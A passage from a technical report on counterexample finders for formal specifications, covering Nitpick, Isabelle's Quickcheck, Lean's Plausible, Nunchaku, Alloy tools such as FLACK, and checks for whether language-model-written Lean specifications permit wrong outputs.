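1. The first guest checks in and receives a card with keys 4 and 2. The lock holds key 4. She doesn't go to the room yet.
2. The second guest checks in to the same room and receives a card with keys 2 and 3.
3. The first guest checks in again and receives a card with keys 3 and 1, but opens the door with her *old* card. The lock now holds key 2. She owns the room and it is empty, so it counts as safe.
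4. The second guest's card matches key 2, so he can walk in.

Jackson had already found this flaw with Alloy. The repair leaves the locks as they are, but a room now counts as safe only if its owner has also used the latest card. That may be enough for some hotels, but one that wants to protect guests who mix up their cards would need different locks.

The other system was a set of typing rules meant to keep private data from leaking. The rules label a command "High" if it changes only private variables, and a theorem states that running a High command leaves all public variables unchanged. Blanchette and Nipkow deliberately underconstrained the rule for running two commands in sequence by removing an assumption, so that it checked only the first command. When they tested the theorem with Nitpick, it found a counterexample, a High command that does nothing and then sets a public variable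 to true.

### How it compared with other finders

For a broader test, Blanchette and Nipkow took theorems from 20 Isabelle theories and randomly replaced constants or swapped arguments, which made most of the theorems false. They compared Nitpick with Refute, an earlier model finder by Tjark Weber, and with Quickcheck, which evaluates a statement on random values and so needs statements that Isabelle can execute. Each tool had ten seconds per statement. There were 200 statements per theory, which makes 4,000, although the paper's text gives the total as 3,200. The table shows a few of the theories and the totals for all 20.

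| Theory | Quickcheck: found / executable | Refute: genuine + potential | Nitpick: genuine + potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 78 / 130 | 3 + 113 | 117 + 9 |
| Topology | 0 / 0 | 124 + 4 | 139 + 3 |
| MacLaurin (real numbers) | 43 / 62 | 0 + 0 | 26 + 7 |
| Ordinal (set theory) | 0 / 66 | 10 + 3 | 12 + 0 |
| All 20 theories | 664 / 1,127 | 989 + 561 | 2,166 + 154 |

Nitpick found genuine counterexamples for 54% of the statements. Quickcheck could execute fewer than a third of the statements and succeeded on 59% of those. Refute marked many of its results as potential because its treatment of infinite types is unsound. Nitpick did poorly on real arithmetic, complicated set theory and systems with many states.

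These percentages are weak evidence of how often Nitpick would catch a real specification error, because the test contained few, if any, statements that were true but weaker than intended.

Blanchette and Nipkow also ran Nitpick on 2,729 problems from TPTP, a public library for testing theorem provers. Most were theorems, so there was little to refute. Nitpick refuted 293 and Refute 214. Other programs had supposedly proved five of the formulas that Nitpick refuted, and this exposed two bugs in the prover TPS and one in LEO-II.

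### Which behaviours does the C++ memory model allow?

When several threads of a program share memory, a processor or compiler may reorder their reads and writes to save time. A *memory model* defines which results are allowed. In 2011 a new C++ standard was nearly finished, and researchers had translated a large part of its memory model from English into about 1,200 lines of Isabelle. Blanchette and colleagues used Nitpick to check which results this formal version allows.

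In one of the small test programs, x and y start at 0. The first thread writes 1 to x and then reads y, while the second writes 1 to y and then reads x. If the threads took turns, they couldn't both read 0, because if the first thread reads 0 from y, the second has not yet written to y and will later read 1 from x. The draft standard nevertheless allows both to read 0 if the program uses "relaxed" memory operations.

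The researchers described the program's six memory operations, with both reads returning 0, and used `satisfy` to ask for an execution that the model accepts. Nitpick found one in 4.7 seconds. They then changed all four operations in the threads to sequentially consistent ones, the strictest kind, and Nitpick reported after 4.0 seconds that no such execution exists. Both results matched their understanding of the draft.

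The second answer is stronger than an ordinary failure to find an example because the program has six operations and no loops, so the search could cover every possible execution. Another test modelled a simple lock with a loop. Nitpick excluded the unwanted behaviour for one, two and three rounds of the loop, and the last search took 378 seconds. These searches don't rule out the behaviour for more rounds, where the researchers relied on the small scope hypothesis.

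Getting this far took several days of work by people who knew Nitpick's internals. At first, Nitpick never finished translating the model. It also produced relations with 23 columns, while Alloy users learn to avoid relations with more than three. The researchers built their workarounds into Nitpick as general improvements. One is an option that turns off the value ?, which speeds up the search but can make Nitpick miss models if a definition needs a value that it left out.

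They compared Nitpick with CPPMEM, a tool written for this memory model that lists possible executions one by one. On a program with 10 strict memory operations, CPPMEM took 90.5 seconds to rule out an unwanted result, and Nitpick took 11 seconds. With 13 operations, CPPMEM took more than 10,000 seconds and Nitpick took 40. CPPMEM was much faster on the relaxed versions of the same programs.

The tests found no new flaws in the draft standard, which CPPMEM had already helped to correct. They found many mistakes in the latest Isabelle version of the model, such as missing parentheses and "for all" in place of "there exists". Someone had introduced these while moving the model to another specification language, and nobody had noticed, even though other researchers were already basing formal proofs on that version. The proofs were about the formula as written, whereas the testers could compare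 the test programs' results with the English text.

### Judging the axioms of Gödel's ontological argument

In 1970 Kurt Gödel sketched a proof that a God-like being necessarily exists. He defined a being as God-like if it has every "positive" property, and described positive properties only through axioms. Logicians have formalized several versions of the proof in Isabelle. Benzmüller (2026) uses Nitpick in *Proofs Without Nominals* to judge whether one of the axioms has its intended meaning.

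In a footnote, Gödel lets people combine "any number" of positive properties into another positive property. In the usual formal version, if every property in a set is positive, then so is their conjunction, the property of having them all. Benzmüller and Dana Scott had earlier left three questions about the argument open, because automatic provers had found no proofs and Nitpick had found no countermodels. Benzmüller now answers all three with proofs, which means that no countermodels existed.

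He considers these proofs too easy because they apply the axiom to the *empty* set. Everything trivially has all the properties in an empty set, so the axiom implies that the property everything has is positive, even if no other property has been shown to be positive. Now suppose a God-like being were impossible. Being God-like would then be the property that nothing has, and applying the axiom to the set containing only God-likeness would make that property positive too. But the two properties are opposites, and by another axiom exactly one of a property and its opposite is positive. These two axioms alone therefore prove that a God-like being is possible. Gödel's argument is supposed to need a further axiom for this step, about what positive properties imply, so the formal conjunction axiom is overconstrained.

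Benzmüller's repair requires the set to contain at least two different properties. To test it, he checked with Nitpick whether the possibility of a God-like being still follows from the new axiom and the one about opposites. Nitpick found a countermodel and reported it as genuine, which was the result he wanted.

In one of the three versions of the argument, though, even the full set of axioms no longer proves that a God-like being is possible after the repair. The countermodel has one possible world and one individual, which doesn't exist in that world, and the only positive property is the one that nothing has. The new conjunction axiom holds here because there are no two positive properties to combine. Benzmüller traced the problem to a requirement that certain properties be non-empty, which this version had placed in a definition that several axioms share. When he applied the requirement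 only where the argument needs it, the axioms again proved that a God-like being is possible.

He also wrote out this countermodel in Lean, whose kernel verified it, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Nitpick. For the other countermodels, the project's automated build reruns Nitpick and checks that it still gives the expected answer. These results don't show what Gödel meant by "any number", and Benzmüller doesn't claim that Gödel intended the restriction to two properties.

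## How do Quickcheck in Isabelle and Plausible in Lean test a statement?

Isabelle's Quickcheck and Lean's Plausible test a statement by putting concrete values into it and computing whether it holds. This is simpler than Nitpick's method, which translates the whole statement into a problem for a SAT solver. Testing a statement on concrete values is called *property-based testing*. *Designing Effective Property-Based Testing Frameworks* (Keles, 2026) describes it as combining propositions that a user writes with test cases that a program generates. Almost every major programming language now has several tools for it. Quickcheck and Plausible both follow QuickCheck, a Haskell tool.

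Isabelle's own test files include the false claim `rev (xs @ ys) = rev xs @ rev ys`, where `@` joins two lists and `rev` reverses one. A tool could test it like this:

1. Generate values, such as xs = [4, 7] and ys = [2].
2. Check the claim's assumptions and discard the values if they fail. This claim has no assumptions.
3. Evaluate the conclusion. The left side is [2, 7, 4] and the right side is [7, 4, 2], so these values are a counterexample.
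4. *Shrink* the counterexample, by trying smaller values and keeping any that still break the claim. This might end with xs = [0] and ys = [1].

The last pair can't get much smaller, because the claim holds if either list is empty or if both are [0]. It also makes the mistake easy to see. Reversing [0, 1] gives [1, 0], so the right side should have been `rev ys @ rev xs`.

### Turning a statement into a program

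Quickcheck translates the statement and all the definitions it uses into a program in ML or Haskell. *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* (Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, 2011) describes this as using the ML compiler as a fast evaluator. Quickcheck can then try millions of cases within seconds, according to Bulwahn's doctoral thesis on the tool, *Counterexample Generation for Higher-Order Logic* (2013). However, Quickcheck can only test statements whose definitions it can execute.

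Quickcheck also needs a *generator*, a small program that produces values of a given type, for every type in the statement. It derives the generator automatically for types with an ordinary recursive definition. A list, for example, is either empty or an element followed by another list. To produce all lists up to a limit i, the exhaustive generator tries the empty list and then every element followed by every list up to i − 1. It tests each list as it produces it, because storing a million cases first would fill the memory.

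Quickcheck needs a special method to generate functions as test inputs. In random testing, it generates a function's value only when the program calls the function, and stores the value in a table so that the same input always gives the same output. In exhaustive testing, it starts with constant functions and changes their values at one input after another.

Some types have conditions that most values from a simple generator would violate. Red-black trees, for example, are search trees that have to stay balanced in a particular way. The user can tell Quickcheck to build them only from the empty tree and the operation `insert`, which preserves the balance. All the resulting trees are valid, but Quickcheck may produce the same tree several times and is not guaranteed to reach every tree up to a given size.

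### Four ways to choose the values

Assumptions make testing harder, because a case that violates them says nothing about the conclusion. Bulwahn illustrates this with the function `take n xs`, which returns the first n elements of a list. The claim is that if $n \le m$ and $m$ is at most the length of xs, then

$$\text{take } n\ (\text{take } m\ xs) = \text{take } n\ xs$$

Quickcheck has four strategies, and the table shows the first four cases each one tries. Each entry gives the values of n, m and xs, and a cross marks a case that violates an assumption.

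| Strategy | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2, 3, [a₁, a₁] ✗ | 4, 1, [] ✗ | 1, 2, [a₃, a₁, a₂] | 2, 4, [a₂, a₁] ✗ |
| Exhaustive | 0, 0, [] | 1, 0, [] ✗ | 0, 1, [] ✗ | 0, 0, [a₁] |
| Smart | 0, 0, [] | 0, 0, [a₁] | 0, 1, [a₁] | 1, 1, [a₁] |
| Symbolic | 0, any, any | at least 1, 0, any ✗ | at least 1, at least 1, [] ✗ | 1, at least 1, any non-empty list |

Random testing wastes three of its four cases. Exhaustive testing wastes two and must try many small cases before it reaches a list with two elements.

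*Smart* testing first analyses the assumptions, then builds a generator that produces only values satisfying them. Bulwahn explains in *Smart test data generators via logic programming* that a compiler rewrites the assumptions as a logic program, which can produce suitable inputs as well as check given ones.

*Symbolic* testing, or *narrowing*, leaves values unspecified until evaluation requires them. If n is 0, both sides of the equation are the empty list whatever m and xs are, so one case covers infinitely many concrete ones. If n is at least 1 and m is 0, the first assumption fails, so narrowing can discard all lists at once.

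The difference matters for restrictive assumptions, such as "the list is sorted". Bulwahn counted 1,421,542,641 lists up to size 14, of which 8,191 (about one in 174,000) were sorted. He measured how long each strategy took to check *true* claims up to a given size, since a true claim forces the tool to go through every case. One claim was that removing duplicates from a sorted list leaves it sorted. At size 14, exhaustive testing took 404 seconds and narrowing took 0.2 seconds. At size 15, exhaustive testing exceeded the one-hour limit. At size 20, narrowing took 23 seconds and smart testing took 0.8 seconds.

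Narrowing isn't always faster, because it does more work for each case. For the claim that removing the first element from a list without duplicates leaves a list without duplicates, exhaustive testing took 38 seconds at size 13, narrowing took 364 seconds, and smart testing took 0.7 seconds.

Bulwahn also planted typos in the code that deletes an element from three kinds of search tree, and tested whether the trees stayed balanced and in order. For one kind, smart testing and narrowing found errors in five more cases than exhaustive testing did. Exhaustive testing still found no errors in these five cases when Bulwahn let it run for an hour.

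### How Quickcheck compares with Nitpick

In Blanchette and Nipkow's 2010 comparison, Quickcheck could execute fewer than a third of the statements. Bulwahn repeated the experiment with the newer Quickcheck on 13 Isabelle theories. He again altered theorems at random, used 400 statements per theory, and gave each tool 30 seconds per statement. The table shows how many genuine counterexamples the tools found in some of the theories, and the totals for all 13. It leaves out smart testing, which was not part of this experiment.

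| Theory | Random | Exhaustive | Narrowing | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD (common divisors) | 203 | 203 | 228 | 216 |
| MacLaurin (real numbers) | 44 | 44 | 45 | 19 |
| Relation | 248 | 251 | 248 | 247 |
| List | 197 | 197 | 215 | 245 |
| Max-Card-Matching (graphs) | 152 | 212 | 212 | 214 |
| Regular-Sets (formal languages) | 154 | 152 | 210 | 142 |
| All 13 theories (of 5,200) | 2,643 | 2,726 | 2,827 | 2,866 |

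The totals are close, but Bulwahn left out theories that Quickcheck obviously couldn't execute, such as those with axioms instead of definitions. Nitpick can still search for counterexamples in such theories. The altered theorems also include some terms that no user could type in, and Bulwahn attributes part of the difference between the tools to these terms.

Quickcheck improved largely because it changed how it tests *polymorphic* claims, which are claims about every type. It used to test them on integers, but now prefers small finite types, where it can decide "for all" and "there exists" by going through every element. In the theory about relations, switching from integers to finite types raised the number of statements it could execute from 230 to 395 out of 400, and the number of counterexamples that exhaustive testing found from 155 to 251.

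The tools often succeed on different statements. For GCD, narrowing found 23 counterexamples that Nitpick missed, and Nitpick found 11 that narrowing missed. Bulwahn describes two cases that show why:

- A theorem about integer division had six assumptions, two of which the random changes had altered. Quickcheck immediately found a counterexample with numbers between −3 and 3, while Nitpick needed seven minutes. Arithmetic is easy to compute but awkward to translate into true/false variables.
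- A false claim about graphs required a graph with four vertices and a matching, meaning a set of edges that share no endpoints. Nitpick found one in a few seconds, narrowing took about 30 seconds, and exhaustive testing about a minute. Random testing found nothing even with 100,000 attempts for each size.

Quickcheck also responds faster than Nitpick. Random and exhaustive testing found nearly all their counterexamples within half a second, about the time Nitpick takes to start. This makes Quickcheck suitable for running automatically while someone writes, and Nitpick can run next if Quickcheck finds nothing.

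### From SlimCheck to Plausible

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, used to include a port of Haskell's QuickCheck called SlimCheck. In a July forum thread, *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, Bayer (2024) asked whether Lean had tools like those he knew from Isabelle. Henrik Böving, who had written most of the port, replied that SlimCheck was the only tool specifically for this purpose. Another developer, Kim Morrison, added that nobody had seriously worked on SlimCheck since its first version and that it still lacked basic generators.

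Few people seemed to use it. Mike Hicks, who wanted better testing in Lean, found almost no uses in a quick search of GitHub. Bayer pointed out that the search might be misleading, because a user who finds a counterexample usually corrects the statement and deletes the call to the tool.

In October 2024, Böving began moving SlimCheck into a separate package so that programmers could use it without Mathlib. The package, now called Plausible, tests statements with random values. Users can run it as a command or as a *tactic*, an instruction that normally builds part of a proof.

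Reservoir's *Plausible*, the package's page in Lean's package index, gives this example:

```
example (xs ys : Array Nat) : xs.size = ys.size → xs = ys := by
  plausible
```

The statement claims that two arrays of natural numbers are equal if they have the same size. Plausible reports:

```
Found a counter-example!
xs := #[0]
ys := #[1]
guard: 1 = 1
issue: #[0] = #[1] does not hold
(0 shrinks)
```

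The line beginning with "guard" shows that the assumption holds, since the arrays `#[0]` and `#[1]` both have size 1, and the next line shows that the conclusion fails. This example needed no shrinking. Two empty arrays would not be a counterexample, because they are equal.

### What Lean needs to know about a type

Plausible looks up how to test a statement through *type classes*. A type class lists operations that a type or proposition can have, and an *instance* of the class (not an instance of a specification) provides them. Plausible's *Testable Class*, part of the package's documentation, describes three that matter here:

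- `SampleableExt` provides random values of a type.
- `Shrinkable` provides smaller versions of a value, with a proof that they really are smaller. Shrinking therefore always ends.
- `Testable` provides a procedure for testing a proposition.

To test the claim "for all natural numbers i and j, $i \le j$", Lean assembles a test from a way to sample natural numbers and a procedure for computing whether $i \le j$ is true. A statement that has such a procedure is called *decidable*. If Plausible finds a counterexample, it looks for a smaller version that still makes the claim false, takes the first one it finds, and repeats this until no smaller version does.

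Users have to supply some of these parts for their own types. The documentation's example is a type of pairs of natural numbers x and y with $x \le y$. Sampling x and y independently would violate the condition about half the time, so the sampler chooses x and a difference d, and sets y to x + d, which makes every pair valid. For simple recursive types, Lean can derive the generator if the user adds `deriving Arbitrary` to the definition.

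A test in Plausible can succeed, fail, or give up because too many samples violated the assumptions. A failure must include a proof that the proposition is false, so Plausible can't report a counterexample to a true statement. Isabelle's Nitpick has no such guarantee.

By default, Plausible tries to find 100 samples that satisfy the statement's assumptions and doesn't count the others. In one example from its documentation, Plausible tests the claim that every even number is below 100. It discards odd numbers and reports 258 as a counterexample.

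If all 100 samples pass, the tactic behaves like `admit`, which accepts a goal without a proof. The rest of the file then compiles as though the theorem were true, so a user who forgets to replace `plausible` with a proof has only tested the theorem. Lean still records the gap, as it does for `sorry`, its placeholder for missing proofs.

If Plausible gives up, it reports an error. This can be a useful warning that a theorem is vacuous, since no sample can satisfy contradictory assumptions. But the same error occurs when the assumptions are hard to satisfy by chance.

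Plausible tests polymorphic claims on integers, as the older Quickcheck did. For the claim that joining two lists in either order gives the same result, whatever type their elements have, it finds the counterexample [−4] and [1]. Integers work well for claims like this one, but they cannot refute the claim that every type has two different elements, which is true of the integers but false of a type with only one element.

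A similar problem arises when a claim concerns every structure that satisfies certain axioms. Bulwahn's example is the false claim that every antisymmetric relation is transitive. A relation is antisymmetric if it never holds in both directions between two different elements. Isabelle already had two antisymmetric relations, equality and $\le$ on the natural numbers, but both are transitive, so testing the claim on them finds no counterexample. Quickcheck can also generate relations itself and check them against the axioms. This produced a counterexample with three elements, where the relation holds from a₂ to a₃ and from a₃ to a₁, but not from a₂ to a₁. Bulwahn warns that this method only works when a small counterexample exists, because testing is a poor way to find functions that satisfy a set of axioms.

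### Claims that resist testing

Testing, like Nitpick, has difficulty refuting a claim that some number has a property, because no set of samples covers all the numbers. Narrowing doesn't help. Given the claim that some natural number equals its successor, it keeps trying larger numbers. Bulwahn points out that a simple rule for comparing terms would immediately show that a number and its successor always differ.

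The position of "there exists" matters, though. One of Plausible's examples is the claim that if a list contains a number below 3, then all its numbers are below 5. Because "there exists" is in the assumption, Plausible can rewrite the claim as "for every x in the list, if x is below 3, then all the numbers are below 5". It then only needs to pick an x, and the list [0, 5] is a counterexample.

The opposite happens with a "for all" in the assumption. Feng and colleagues use the true claim that an array without negative numbers has a non-negative sum. Written without "if", it becomes

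$$(\exists i,\ i < \text{size} \wedge \text{arr}[i] < 0) \;\vee\; \text{sum}(\text{arr}) \ge 0$$

To find a counterexample, a tool has to show that the first part is false, which Plausible can't do directly. But i is a position in the array, so it has only finitely many possible values. Feng and colleagues extended Plausible to look for such limits on variables in a statement's inequalities. Lean's automatic tactics then try to prove that the limit is correct. If they succeed, the tool checks every i from 0 to size − 1. Without this proof, the tool might miss a suitable i beyond the limit and report a false counterexample.

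Suppose the claim instead required the sum to be *greater* than 0. The empty array has no positions to check, so the first part is false, and its sum is 0, so the second part is false too. The extended tool could use the empty array as a counterexample. Feng and colleagues don't claim to handle existentials without such limits, but they found the limits are common in statements about programs, where variables are often array positions.

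Definitions that a computer can't execute are a harder obstacle. The empty set is a counterexample to the version of the extreme value theorem that doesn't exclude it. Plausible can't find this counterexample because it can't sample compact sets of real numbers or compute whether a function on the real numbers has a maximum on such a set. In the thread that Bayer started, Mathlib developer Eric Wieser objected that SlimCheck only worked with decidable propositions. Lean has tactics that can prove many individual facts without a general decision procedure, and he wanted SlimCheck to use them as well.

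### What it takes to test database queries

A new subject usually needs its own samplers and decision procedures. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) provides these for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The system is meant to catch mistakes when a language model translates an ordinary question into SQL. It takes two translations of the question and tries to prove in Lean that they return the same result for every possible database. If their results differ for any database, at least one translation is wrong.

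To search for a database on which two queries differ, Gadgil and colleagues had to provide two things:

- *A database sampler.* It generates rows as simple records and collects them into tables, and it favours many small databases over a few large ones. It can also shrink a database.
- *A way to decide whether two results are equal.* Lean has to be able to execute both queries on a given database and compare the sets of rows they return.

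In one example, the first query lists the names of employees who have a matching department at location 3, and the second lists all employees. Plausible found a database and shrank it four times, leaving one employee and no departments. On this database, the first query returns no rows and the second returns one.

Gadgil and colleagues tested the system on two collections of query pairs from earlier research. In the smaller one, 29 of the 64 pairs were not equivalent, and the search found counterexamples for 8 of them. A language model suggested databases for 7 more, and Lean confirmed that these were counterexamples.

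The larger collection had 397 pairs, of which only 4 were not equivalent. The search returned 15 counterexamples, but none were for those 4 pairs. Gadgil and colleagues concluded that all 15 came from the way they had modelled SQL in Lean, and discarded them. Plausible's counterexamples were correct, because the two formal queries in each pair did give different results. The fault was in the Lean model of SQL, which is itself a specification and can differ from what its writers meant.

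### Model finding in Lean

Plausible has no equivalent of Nitpick's search through whole structures. Blanchette and Simon Cruanes developed Nunchaku, a successor to Nitpick meant to work with several proof assistants. Each proof assistant would translate its statements into Nunchaku's language, and Nunchaku would pass them to an existing solver.

Lean is a difficult case because it has *dependent types*, which are types that depend on values. An example is the type of lists with exactly n elements, which Isabelle's type system can't express. Cruanes and Blanchette (2016), in *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory*, propose removing the value from the type and turning it into an assumption. A claim about all lists in this type becomes

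$$\forall v : \text{List}\ \alpha,\ \text{inv}(n, v) \rightarrow \varphi(v)$$

where $\text{inv}(n, v)$ requires the ordinary list v to have n elements. They treat algebraic structures in a similar way. A monoid, for example, is a type with an associative operation and a neutral element. The translation keeps the operation and the element, drops the proofs of the axioms, and adds the axioms themselves as conditions. Nunchaku could then invent a monoid to refute a claim, whereas a tester that relies on known examples can only try those.

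Le Hénaff (2018), in *Meta-programming with the Lean proof assistant*, built a prototype that connected Nunchaku to Lean 3, then the current version. To test the claim that n + n = 3n for every natural number n, the prototype collected and translated Lean's definitions of the natural numbers, addition and multiplication. Nunchaku returned n = 1, for which the two sides are 2 and 3. The prototype couldn't translate quotient types, which treat certain different values as equal. It also failed on dependent types, which Lean uses to represent structures such as groups. Le Hénaff hoped to add the proposed translation later, but without it the tool was of little use for much of Mathlib.

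Slides from a 2019 meeting of the Lean Forward project still list Lean among Nunchaku's connections and describe the work as ongoing. But the latest version on Nunchaku's OCaml package page, *nunchaku* (2018), is from October 2018, and in the 2024 discussion Böving knew of no tool like Nitpick for Lean. Jannis Limperg, another participant, attributed this to the amount of work required and the small academic reward. Even in Isabelle, Nunchaku has not replaced Nitpick as planned. When Blanchette added Nunchaku to Isabelle's main library, he wrote in the history of *HOL/Nunchaku.thy* that he wanted to move Nitpick out within one or two years, but Benzmüller was still using Nitpick in 2026.

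Lean does have more specialised tools. Böving mentions `omega`, which can suggest counterexamples to statements about linear integer arithmetic, and LeanSAT, which can do the same for statements about true/false values and fixed-length bit strings. Both may ignore parts of a statement that they don't support, so the counterexamples they suggest can be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in the same discussion, hoped that Lean would one day disprove statements about topological spaces by trying a random space with three points.

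Language models offer another way to find counterexamples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose a counterexample together with a Lean proof that it works. The proof replaces a computation, so in principle this method also covers statements that Plausible can't execute. For the faulty extreme value theorem, a model would need to propose the empty set and prove that it contains no point where the function reaches a maximum.

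## How can a tool show that a specification permits too much?

When a specification permits an unwanted case, that case is one of its instances, so a tool can find it but can't determine that the case is unwanted. A person may notice the case while browsing instances, or may have written an assertion that the case violates. For programs, a tool can also start from a correct output and look for other outputs that the postcondition accepts.

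### Browsing instances

Browsing works well for small models. In the earlier tree model, 12 of the 26 different structures contain a node with two parents, so a user will probably see one of them after a few clicks.

Most models have far more instances. Ringert and Sullivan point out in *Abstract Alloy Instances* (2023) that hundreds or even thousands can remain after symmetry breaking, and that the Analyzer shows them in an effectively random order. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 instances are unwanted and the order is random. Someone who looks at 20 instances then has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

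### Checking an assertion that should follow

Checking an assertion is much quicker because it searches for the unwanted case directly. Ringert and Sullivan give the example of a gradebook whose policy lets people grade an assignment if they are the instructor or an assistant in the class it belongs to. The assertion to check is that nobody can grade an assignment they have to complete themselves. Alloy finds a counterexample with three assignments, two classes, two students and a professor. One of the students is an assistant in a class and also has to complete an assignment from it, but this is hard to spot among the other arrows in the diagram.

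Ringert and Sullivan wrote a tool that removes the irrelevant parts of a counterexample. It takes out a part and uses the solver to check whether any valid instance containing the remaining parts satisfies the assertion. If none does, the removed part had nothing to do with the failure. In the gradebook example, this leaves one student, one class, one assignment and the arrows between them.

This doesn't help with ordinary browsing. If the user enters a `run` command without a condition, every valid instance satisfies it, so no part of an instance is more relevant than any other.

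### From the counterexample to the faulty line

A counterexample shows that the model and the assertion disagree, but not which line of the model is wrong. *FLACK* describes a tool that tries to find the line by comparing the counterexample with a very similar instance in which the assertion holds. In the state machine model described earlier, this line is at fault:

```
all s: State | s.transition = none => s in FSM.stop
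```

The specification lacks the converse, that stop states have no outgoing transitions, so the arrow should have been `<=>`. Asserting the converse produces a counterexample in which State0 is the start state, State3 is the stop state, and the transitions are 0→1, 0→3, 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1, the last of which leaves the stop state.

The tool then works in three steps:

1. *Find the closest satisfying instance.* An ordinary search would usually return a completely different state machine. The tool instead uses a partial MaxSAT solver, which has to satisfy all of the "hard" conditions and as many of the "soft" ones as possible. The facts and the assertion are hard, and the values of the variables in the counterexample are soft. The result is the same state machine without the transition 3→1.
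2. *Select the relevant lines.* The two instances differ in a transition from State3 to State1, and State3 is also the stop state. Only two lines in the model involve both transitions and stop states. One is the faulty line, and the other requires that the stop state is reachable from every state.
3. *Score the parts of these lines.* The tool evaluates each part for State1 and State3 in both instances. A part scores higher if its truth value changes, or if its value involves the states that differ.

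Both instances satisfy every fact in the model, so each complete line is true in both, and the third step therefore examines the parts of each line. The condition "State3 has no outgoing transitions" is false in the counterexample and true in the other instance. The faulty implication scores 1.58, including the points from its parts. Its condition alone scores 1.25, and the requirement about reachability scores 0.5. The tool also marks the arrow as the likely mistake because the expressions on either side of it have different scores.

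The faulty line excluded nothing. If a state has no outgoing transitions, the only state reachable from it is itself, so the reachability requirement already makes it the stop state. An Alloy user could discover this by turning the line into an assertion and checking it against the remaining facts. A fact that follows from the others isn't necessarily wrong, but it is worth rechecking.

The researchers tested their tool on 152 faulty models, most of them from students' homework. It ranked the faulty expression first in 91 models and among the top five in 126. It failed on ten, in many cases because the model lacked a constraint and no existing line was wrong. This weakness matters here because forgetting a constraint is probably the simplest way to write a specification that permits too much.

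Many of the homework models had no assertions, so the researchers wrote some after looking at the corrected versions. Someone writing a new model has no corrected version. Assertions can reveal that the facts express a requirement badly, as happened with the stop state, but only if someone has thought of the requirement.

### Searching for a wrong output

To test a program's postcondition, a tool can use a few examples of correct behaviour instead of an assertion. The tool takes an input with a known correct output and tries other outputs for the same input. If the postcondition accepts one of them, it permits too much.

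Feng and colleagues use this method to check specifications that a language model has written in Lean. Let X be a set of inputs, and let $\hat{O}(i)$ be the set of intended outputs for input i. The formula $\varphi(i, o)$ means that the postcondition accepts output o for input i. They define:

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad \forall i \in X,\ \forall o \in \hat{O}(i),\ \varphi(i, o)$$

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad \forall i \in X,\ \forall o \notin \hat{O}(i),\ \neg\varphi(i, o)$$

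A postcondition that isn't sound is overconstrained, and one that isn't complete is underconstrained.

The language model writes about ten test cases along with its draft, each with an input i and one intended output $\hat{o}$. The system checks three things for each test:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The intended output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for this input.

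If one of the first two checks fails, the specification forbids an intended case or the test is wrong. Only the third check can show that the specification permits too much, and it tests only the postcondition. A precondition that is too loose passes all three, because none of them uses an input that the precondition should exclude.

The third check assumes that $\hat{o}$ is the only correct output, so it becomes the claim

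$$\forall o \neq \hat{o},\ \neg\varphi(i, o)$$

Plausible looks for a counterexample to this claim, which would be a wrong output that the postcondition accepts. The Proofs and Intuitions blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* mentions the extreme case of a postcondition that is just `true`. Since this postcondition accepts every output, the first wrong output that the tool tries will be a counterexample.

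Less obvious faults may need a wrong output that resembles the right one. The search therefore begins with random outputs and then makes small changes to $\hat{o}$, which depend on its type:

| Type of output | Changes |
|---|---|
| True or false | Flip the value |
| Number or character | Add or subtract a small amount; for integers, also change the sign |
| Pair | Change one component, or swap them if both have the same type |
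| Array, list or string | Change, delete or insert an element |

The rules also combine, so for an array of arrays the tool can change a number inside one of the inner arrays.

Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same values as the input, but doesn't restrict how often each value occurs. For the input [2, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 2]. A random array will rarely meet both requirements, but deleting one 2 from the correct output gives [1, 2], which the specification accepts even though it is wrong.

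A specification that requires the right elements but not the right order is harder to catch this way. For the input [3, 1, 2], the wrong output [2, 1, 3] would expose it, but none of the changes in the table can reorder [1, 2, 3] in a single step. The tool would have to combine several changes or generate such an array at random, which is more likely with a very short test such as [2, 1].

### An implication in place of an equivalence

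The rotated-array task from the beginning of this report shows how the third check works. Feng and colleagues say an array has a *drop* wherever an element is followed by a smaller one, counting the first element as following the last. An array is a rotated sorted array if it has at most one drop. For example, [4, 1, 2, 3] has one, from 4 to 1, and [1, 2, 3] has one, from 3 back to 1. The array [1, 3, 2] has two, so it isn't a rotated sorted array.

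Let R(a) mean that array a has this property. The draft postcondition was

$$\text{result} = \text{true} \;\rightarrow\; R(a)$$

One test has the input [1, 2, 3] and the expected result true. The input satisfies the draft's precondition because it has more than one element, and the expected result satisfies the postcondition because R([1, 2, 3]) holds. For the third check, the tool changes the result to false. The condition "result = true" now fails, so the implication is true and the postcondition accepts this wrong result too. A program that always returns false would therefore satisfy the specification.

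Whether a test exposes this fault depends on its correct answer:

| Input | Correct result | Draft accepts true | Draft accepts false |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | true | Yes | Yes, wrongly |
| [1, 3, 2] | false | No | Yes |

The second test reveals no error. If the draft's implication were reversed, only tests whose correct answer is false would expose the error. Tests for a yes-or-no task should therefore include cases with each correct answer. For each input, the check is complete because there is only one other output to try.

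The draft's other fault, a precondition that excludes arrays such as [5], goes unnoticed in both tests because their arrays are long enough.

### Tasks with several right answers

The third check can go wrong if a task has more than one correct output. Suppose a program should return any element that occurs twice. For the input [3, 3, 5, 5], a test might give 3 as the expected output. If the check adds 2 to this output, the result is 5, which is also correct, so a good postcondition accepts it. The check then wrongly reports a fault in the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) warns of the same problem with an earlier method that also alters outputs.

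Feng and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that it holds for many typical programming exercises. They chose most of the problems in a benchmark for another part of their system partly because the outputs were unique. The assumption probably suits such exercises better than software in general, where a program may return any shortest route or any valid timetable.

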